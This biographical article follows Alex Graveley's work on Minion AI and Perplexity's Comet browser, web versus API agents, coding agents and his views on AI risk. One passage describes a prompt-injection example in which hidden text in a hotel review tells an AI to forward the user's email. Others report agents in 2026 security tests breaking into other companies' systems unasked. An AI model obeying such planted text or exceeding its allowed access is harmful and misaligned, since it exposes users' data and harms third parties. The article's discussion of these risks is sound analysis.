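A hotel booking can easily take ten steps, so an agent that gets each step right 90% of the time would fail about two bookings in three. To complete 90% of bookings, it would need to be about 99% accurate at each step. This is a good argument for the early effort spent on ranking buttons in groups, even though one click could take eleven calls.

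The calculation is too pessimistic in one respect, because many mistakes in a real browser can be undone. An agent that opens the wrong page can go back, and a user who sees the wrong dates can correct them. Minion also stopped to ask the user questions, which broke a long task into shorter stretches with a person at the end of each. So the table applies best to steps where a mistake can't be undone or goes unnoticed.

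### What became of Minion

According to CryptoSlate's profile, Graveley became Minion's chief executive in March 2023, the best available date for the company's founding. The notes to No Priors' interview that year describe Minion as a project in stealth, meaning it was not yet showing its product to the public. An undated listing in E2B's directory of agents, *Minion AI*, describes it as "in waitlist stage". By July 2024, Graveley was describing a working system to Chroma in the present tense.

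It is unclear who got to use it. The waitlist implies that Minion planned to let people in gradually, but no user numbers or announcement of a general release have turned up.

Minion AI's funding is just as unclear. LittleSis' *Leadership & Staff* lists the venture firm Conviction as an owner, though this is weak evidence because users edit the database. Conviction also produces the podcast No Priors, so if the listing is right, the podcast's warm introduction of Graveley came from an investor in his company.

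How Minion ended is also unknown. According to an undated investor directory, Graveley "served as" chief executive, which suggests that he left or that the company closed. The directory gives no date or reason. Minion was still active in July 2024.

Graveley then apparently worked on Comet, a web browser with a built-in agent from the AI search company Perplexity. The only evidence is one line by Antoine Buteau, who lists Comet among Graveley's projects and cites Graveley's résumé. No copy of the résumé has turned up, nor has any first-hand statement about the work from Graveley or Perplexity. The claim is plausible, since Comet does what Minion was meant to do, but even the résumé would be Graveley's own account. Buteau also gives no dates, job title or description of what Graveley built, so the evidence is too thin to credit him with any particular feature of Comet.

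Comet is much better documented than Minion. Perplexity released it on 9 July 2025, according to the MIT AI Agent Index's *Comet*. Nicoud writes in *When my browser booked dinner and emailed my husband* that it went first to subscribers to Perplexity Max, the company's top plan, and then to people on a waiting list. Perplexity launched it worldwide that October, according to NYU's *From research to real world impact* (2025). The company advertised it for "everything that can be delegated", including email, groceries, finances and holidays.

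### Web pages or programming interfaces

Most products that people called agents in 2024 used APIs (application programming interfaces) instead of web pages. A company provides an API so that other software can request data or actions in a fixed format. The model in this kind of agent picks an API from a list, reads the reply and picks the next one.

An API returns a short, structured reply, so nobody has to fit half a megabyte of web page into a model, and a redesign of the website usually breaks nothing. Graveley objected that APIs leave gaps. One API may cover searching for a room and another may cover payment, but neither may cover changing the dates, and a programmer has to find and fill each gap by hand. The website has to let customers do all of these things, and it usually offers several ways to get the same result. In Graveley's words, "If you can do it, it's on the web, more or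 less." His examples of what APIs miss are ordinary, such as a form on a lawyer's website or a restaurant's opening hours.

David Mlcoch, head of the browser-automation company Asteroid, agrees. He told Asplund in *David Mlcoch, co-founder & CEO of Asteroid, on browser automation* that traditional industries still run on software from the 1990s and 2000s that has no APIs. An AI system can arrange an appointment by phone, but someone still has to type it into the old booking program. Mlcoch has an interest in saying so, but his point about old software is hard to dispute.

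Graveley said that Minion had training data from Amazon but none from Etsy, eBay, Shopify or Flipkart, and that the Amazon data improved its results on all four. This gave him the hunch that "the web generalizes", so an agent might not need separate training for each website.

The finding is encouraging but narrower than the hunch. All of these are shopping sites or shop software, with products, baskets and checkouts, and the designers of online shops copy each other, so learning to use one ought to help with the next. The lawyer's form has much less in common with them. Graveley also gave no figures, so the size of the improvement is unknown. Nicoud's dinner booking and email suggest that Comet could handle different kinds of errand a year later, but one person's errands are not enough to tell how often it failed.

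Reading ordinary pages also creates a security problem that Graveley did not raise with Chroma. In a loop like Minion's, the page and the user's request reach the model together, as text. Anyone who can put text on a page can therefore try to give the model instructions, an attack that security researchers call prompt injection. A hotel review could include white text on a white background telling any AI that reads it to open the user's email and forward the latest message. The user would not see the text, but the model might follow it.

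Stopping before payment would not prevent it, because forwarding an email involves no payment. The danger also grows with the agent's access, so an attack can do much more harm through a browser that manages someone's inbox and finances than through one that only looks up hotels. API replies can also contain a stranger's text, so APIs do not remove the problem, but they limit what an agent can do in response.

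The many routes that Graveley liked also carry a risk. *Ninth Circuit: Your AI Agent Can't Violate Hacking Law* (Masnick, 2026) discusses tests that summer in which agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other companies' systems. Masnick thinks the agents were pursuing the goal they had been given by any means available, and had not gone rogue. Those were security tests, not shopping tasks, but an agent free to find another route may find one its user would never have chosen.

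### Amazon tries to keep Comet out

A company that offers an API decides what other software may do with it. An agent that uses the company's website instead bypasses that decision, and Amazon objected when Perplexity's Comet did so. *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot* (Campbell, 2026) dates the start of the companies' public dispute to November 2025. A federal court then granted a preliminary injunction, which temporarily barred Perplexity's agent from buying things for users on Amazon while the case went on.

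The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, lifted the order on 4 August 2026. The court thought Amazon was unlikely to prove that the tool had "accessed" its servers in breach of computer hacking laws (Law360, *9th Circ. Vacates Amazon's Block On Perplexity AI Bot*). It reasoned that a person accesses the servers, using the agent as a tool. The judges added that a ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology" (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban*, 2026).

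Amazon asked the full court to reconsider and called the tool "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported that the court left the ruling in place on 10 September.

This supports Graveley's position. If the user is the one visiting the shop, an agent may be able to go wherever its user can, without waiting for the shop to build an API. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, concludes that retailers and publishers now face agents that no statute lets them bar. That conclusion is too strong, because the ruling concerned a temporary order. The lawsuit was still going on in August (Begeek, *Perplexity force Amazon à accepter une nouvelle réalité du web*, 2026), and a later judgment could differ.

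Websites can also try to stop agents by technical means, whatever the courts decide. Graveley knows those means well from working on hCaptcha.

In a class action in a California federal court, Comet users allege that the browser sends Perplexity the full address of every page a user visits, even when the user has switched off access to browsing history and never opens the assistant (Slashdot's *Perplexity Hit With Class Action Lawsuit Over Comet Browser's Privacy Lapse* (2026)). The court has not yet tested the claim. An agent's need to read the pages it works on would not explain collecting addresses when nobody has asked it to do anything.

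## Views on programming, agents and AI risk, and the present role

Most of Graveley's public views on AI come from two interviews, with No Priors in 2023 and Chroma in July 2024, and from a later essay on coding agents. Both interviews predate major improvements in coding agents.

### Language models as function approximators

Graveley told Chroma that he thinks of language models as function approximators. He had a rough version of this idea while working on Copilot and had since become more convinced of it.

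In mathematics, a function is a rule that gives one output for each input, such as "square the number". An approximator is given only examples of inputs and outputs, and has to estimate the outputs for other inputs. In Graveley's view, a model given a new input finds roughly the two closest examples and gives an answer in between, which is called interpolation.

When its model kept typing "John Doe" into forms, the Minion team added examples close to the cases it got wrong. Squaring numbers illustrates why this can help. If the only examples are that 2 gives 4 and 4 gives 16, a straight line between them puts the answer for 3 at 10 instead of 9. Adding the example that 3.5 gives 12.25 moves the estimate to 9.5. Language models work on text and are far more complicated than a straight line, but adding examples close to a bad answer is still a practical way to fix it.

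This is also why, by 2024, Graveley was "very, very skeptical" of any claim that models can't do something. For years he had heard that they could not handle long inputs, or find several facts scattered through one. Then somebody would put together a dataset and train a model that could.

This view has predicted progress well, especially in programming, but it is a bit too hard to disprove, since a believer can blame any failure on missing examples. It also offers no way to estimate how many examples a task needs or to tell whether anyone could collect them.

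Inputs far from any example cause a related problem. Extending the original line to 10 gives 52, but the right answer is 100. Graveley said he did not find the question of interpolation versus extrapolation very interesting, and Chroma's interviewer agreed that it makes little difference to how people build with models. That seems fair for a developer who can soon collect more data, but the distinction matters much more to someone relying on a system in a situation nobody prepared it for.

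Graveley does think that models generalise, meaning that they do the right thing in cases they haven't seen, and he expects this to "snowball". The two ideas are compatible if "close" is read broadly. In that sense, a form that asks for a phone number is close to one that asks for a name, even though the words differ.

### No single way to build AI software

Programmers can usually work out what ordinary software will do by reading it. Graveley says AI software takes much more trial and error, and that some programmers adapt to this and others don't. When Minion failed at something, the team added a test for it and checked how often the failure happened. Then they decided whether to fix it with a better prompt, a new dataset, or more weight on examples they already had.

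He told Chroma that very few people will look at a 5% success rate and believe that it can reach 70, 80 or 90%, and he advised sticking with it. Copilot's rise from under 10% supports him, but much of that rise came from better models that OpenAI supplied, and teams that persisted with a dead end are seldom interviewed. Persistence alone might not have saved his 2016 assistant either, since it took the transformer, which other people invented, to make the project feasible.

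Asked for one piece of advice for newcomers, Graveley said that no one knows the answer. He doubted that it is knowable, because language and the real world are endlessly complex, and he concluded there is no single way to build AI software. This is slightly at odds with his firm views on persistence and on keeping systems simple, but makes more sense as a warning against fixed methods. Minion's own method of reading web pages changed twice in under two years.

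### Would agents write almost all code?

In the 2023 interview, Graveley reportedly said that Copilot already wrote an unusually high share of some heavy users' code, but that he found it hard to imagine agents writing almost all of it. He was describing what he could picture more than making a forecast, and he gave no date. His view was reasonable for the time, since Copilot suggested blocks of code and a programmer at the keyboard decided whether to keep them.

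Some companies have now reached the point Graveley could not imagine. In *Nobody here writes code by hand any more*, Sapunov (2026) says his own company has. TechSpot's *Microsoft engineer says 'typing code is absolutely over'* (2026) reports a similar view from Fowler, an engineer at Microsoft, which owns Copilot, although Fowler did not think software engineers were becoming unnecessary.

Perplexity is another example, closer to Graveley's own work. In February 2026 it launched Computer, an agent that can create a website, write a report or generate a dataset (Jones, 2026, *Perplexity launches 'Computer' super agent*). Its engineers spent the first month building Computer with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Employees then used Computer to help finish the product, including by changing its own code. Development took two months, compared with six for the Comet browser (Jones, 2026,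 *Perplexity's 'Computer' wasn't always planned*). Jones warns that browsers have their own complexities, so the comparison probably makes Computer's development look more impressive than it was.

These sources are all enthusiasts or companies with something to sell. Constantin (2026), in *GitHub Universe*, gave a broader figure in October, reporting that agents start 40% of pull requests, the proposed changes that programmers submit for review. That is a lot, but it measures who opened the request, not who wrote the code. An agent might open one to change a single line, while a person might open one full of code that an agent wrote. So the figure doesn't show whether agents write almost all code across the industry, though it does show that they are more than a curiosity.

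Sapunov foresaw this change in March 2017, when he argued in the Russian edition of Forbes that AI would take over the work of data scientists and then of programmers, starting with the boring parts such as template websites. He admits that his timeline was off by a few years. Graveley had better access to the technology than almost anyone outside OpenAI and still didn't foresee the change in 2023, which suggests that it happened quickly.

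Programmers still have plenty to do, however. In *Beyond code generation*, on GitHub's blog, Liffen and Holleran (2026) say that writing code got faster but the work around it did not. They have an interest in saying this because they are promoting Copilot's tools for planning, review and investigating faults, but programmers with nothing to sell have the same complaint.

One of them, the developer Rach Smith, says in *The nature of my job has completely changed* (2026) that she can now produce working, tested code orders of magnitude faster than before. She spends her day writing requirements, answering the agent's questions, reading a great deal of code and testing the results, and four hours of this feel like six. She dislikes the work but can't go back to coding without AI, because colleagues who use it would outpace her.

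### Attention as the bottleneck

Graveley argues in his essay "Omniscient Agents" that human attention becomes the scarce resource as agents take on larger software goals. He proposes giving agents much more of the business context while keeping parallel work coordinated.

An agent that has only a description of its own task must guess or interrupt someone. An agent redesigning a login page, for example, can settle several questions without asking anyone if it also knows that the largest customer signs in through an older system and that another agent is rewriting the password code.

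The essay's exact date is not established, but it is probably from 2025 or 2026, because it is about several agents working at once. Kalzumeus Software's *Multiagent coding is the future* (2026) dates the burst of experiments with this approach to the year before November 2026.

*The Orchestration Tax is You* identifies the same problem but proposes a different solution. It compares a person's judgement to a lock, which in programming can be held by only one process at a time. Starting more agents only lengthens the queue. It recommends reviewing several agents' work in one sitting, letting them run longer between checks, and making them prove the "boring 80%" themselves with tests or screenshots.

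Suppose, for illustration, that an agent works alone for an hour on each task and then needs 15 minutes of a person's time. Five agents would keep that person fully busy and finish four tasks an hour, so a sixth would add nothing. If tests removed 80% of the checking, each task would need three minutes of the person's time, and the same person could keep up with 21 agents finishing 20 tasks an hour. In practice, nobody could switch between tasks that quickly for long, as Smith's exhaustion suggests.

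Graveley's proposal would cut the same 15 minutes by having the agent ask fewer questions rather than by reducing checks. But the agent would then make more decisions itself, and a wrong decision based on plenty of context may look very convincing in review.

There is some evidence that better coordination helps. The programmer behind Kalzumeus Software could sensibly run only two or three agents in a terminal. He then tried Grimm, a tool that the hedge fund Situational Awareness built for its own staff. Grimm runs from two to more than a hundred copies of Claude on one machine and lets them talk to each other. He "swiftly fell in love" with it and recommends giving up writing code altogether. He discloses that he consults for the fund and that it has a large stake in Anthropic, which makes Claude, but he gives no measurements that would let readers judge Grimm without relying on his opinion.

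Tenzin Wangdhen describes working with Graveley in "The Power of Focus in Agentic Coding". Wangdhen had been adding agents without much direction, which produced more unfinished work. Graveley turned vague plans for the week into a short handwritten list and worked through it towards one milestone that users would see. Each item needed a "done-state", a result anyone could check once the work had shipped.

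According to Wangdhen, Graveley used "fake work" to mean agent output that neither improves a metric nor removes an obstacle for users. Graveley also warned that preparing a product for huge numbers of users when it has only a handful can be a way of avoiding harder problems. This is good advice for any start-up, but agents make it more pressing because a needless feature no longer takes a programmer two weeks, which used to be a reason not to build it.

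The done-state is a change from Minion, which left the user to decide in the chat whether a task was done. Someone running ten coding agents isn't watching any one of them most of the time, so the standard for finished work has to be set before the work starts.

Wangdhen also reports that Graveley kept prompts short for familiar tasks and saved the context for details specific to the project. This is compatible with "Omniscient Agents", because a model's training already covers how login pages work, but someone has to supply information about the largest customer's old system. Wangdhen's account describes one stretch of work with one colleague and, like the essay, probably dates from 2025 or 2026.

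### Misuse and loss of control

Graveley reportedly told No Priors in 2023 that he was more immediately worried about malicious people using AI than about AI killing humanity. He appreciated that other people study existential risks. He also liked the idea of stress-testing society's defences, including better detection of automated impersonation and spam.

The case for this order of worries is mainly about timing. Spam and impersonation need fluent, cheap text, which models could already produce in 2023, and many people have always wanted to send it. Human extinction would need far more capable systems than anyone had then. Stress-testing means finding the weak points before criminals do. For example, a bank could have its own staff call the helpline with a cloned voice to see whether they can get into an account. Graveley knew this kind of problem from hCaptcha.

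"More immediately" is a modest claim. Someone can expect misuse to arrive first and still think that loss of control would be worse.

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns of human extinction from AI, puts loss of control first among AI risks. In a conversation with Mounk, he agreed that AI differs in principle from ordinary software. Programmers could find and fix the Y2K bug, which came from old programs storing years as two digits. It is much harder to understand what an AI is doing, and therefore to control it. Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), an interview with Soares, discusses the idea that developers grow these systems instead of crafting them, and that training can leave them with "alien drives".

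Malo Bourgon, the institute's chief executive, asked on Clearer Thinking whether it makes sense to talk of controlling a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. If it doesn't, worrying about who controls it misses the main danger. Bourgon also worries that somebody could keep control and gain enormous power over everyone else, which would be misuse on the largest possible scale.

Graveley's account of how people build AI software supports much of Soares's argument, since both think that developers get behaviour out of a model without writing the rules for it. Graveley's answer to bad behaviour is to notice it, add examples and train again. This works well for an error like "John Doe" in a name field, but it would not work if a system's first serious failure were one that people could not notice in time or undo. The best defence of Graveley's approach is that small failures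 may come first and give developers practice, but nothing guarantees that order.

The security tests of summer 2026, in which AI agents broke into other companies' systems, are evidence for both worries. Nobody had asked the agents to attack those companies, so catching malicious users would not have prevented the break-ins. If the agents were only pursuing their assigned goals, this was a mild loss of control. But an agent that can break into a company without instructions could presumably do it for a criminal too. By 2026, Graveley's two categories were harder to separate than in 2023.

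### The present role

Graveley is not known to have held a role after Perplexity, and it is not clear that he still works there. CryptoSlate lists him as Minion AI's current chief executive, but that listing is out of date if he went on to work on Comet.

If Graveley helped with the original version of Comet, he must have joined Perplexity between July 2024, when he was still speaking for Minion, and the browser's release a year later. If not, he could have joined after the release. Jones's report on how Perplexity built Computer quotes only Dmitry Shevelenko, the chief business officer, and doesn't indicate whether Graveley was involved.

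Wangdhen describes a product with a handful of users, which does not sound like Comet, and the use of several coding agents at once, which would have been unusual in Minion's time. Graveley may therefore have worked on, or advised, a small new product in 2025 or 2026. No company name, job title or starting date has been found to confirm this.
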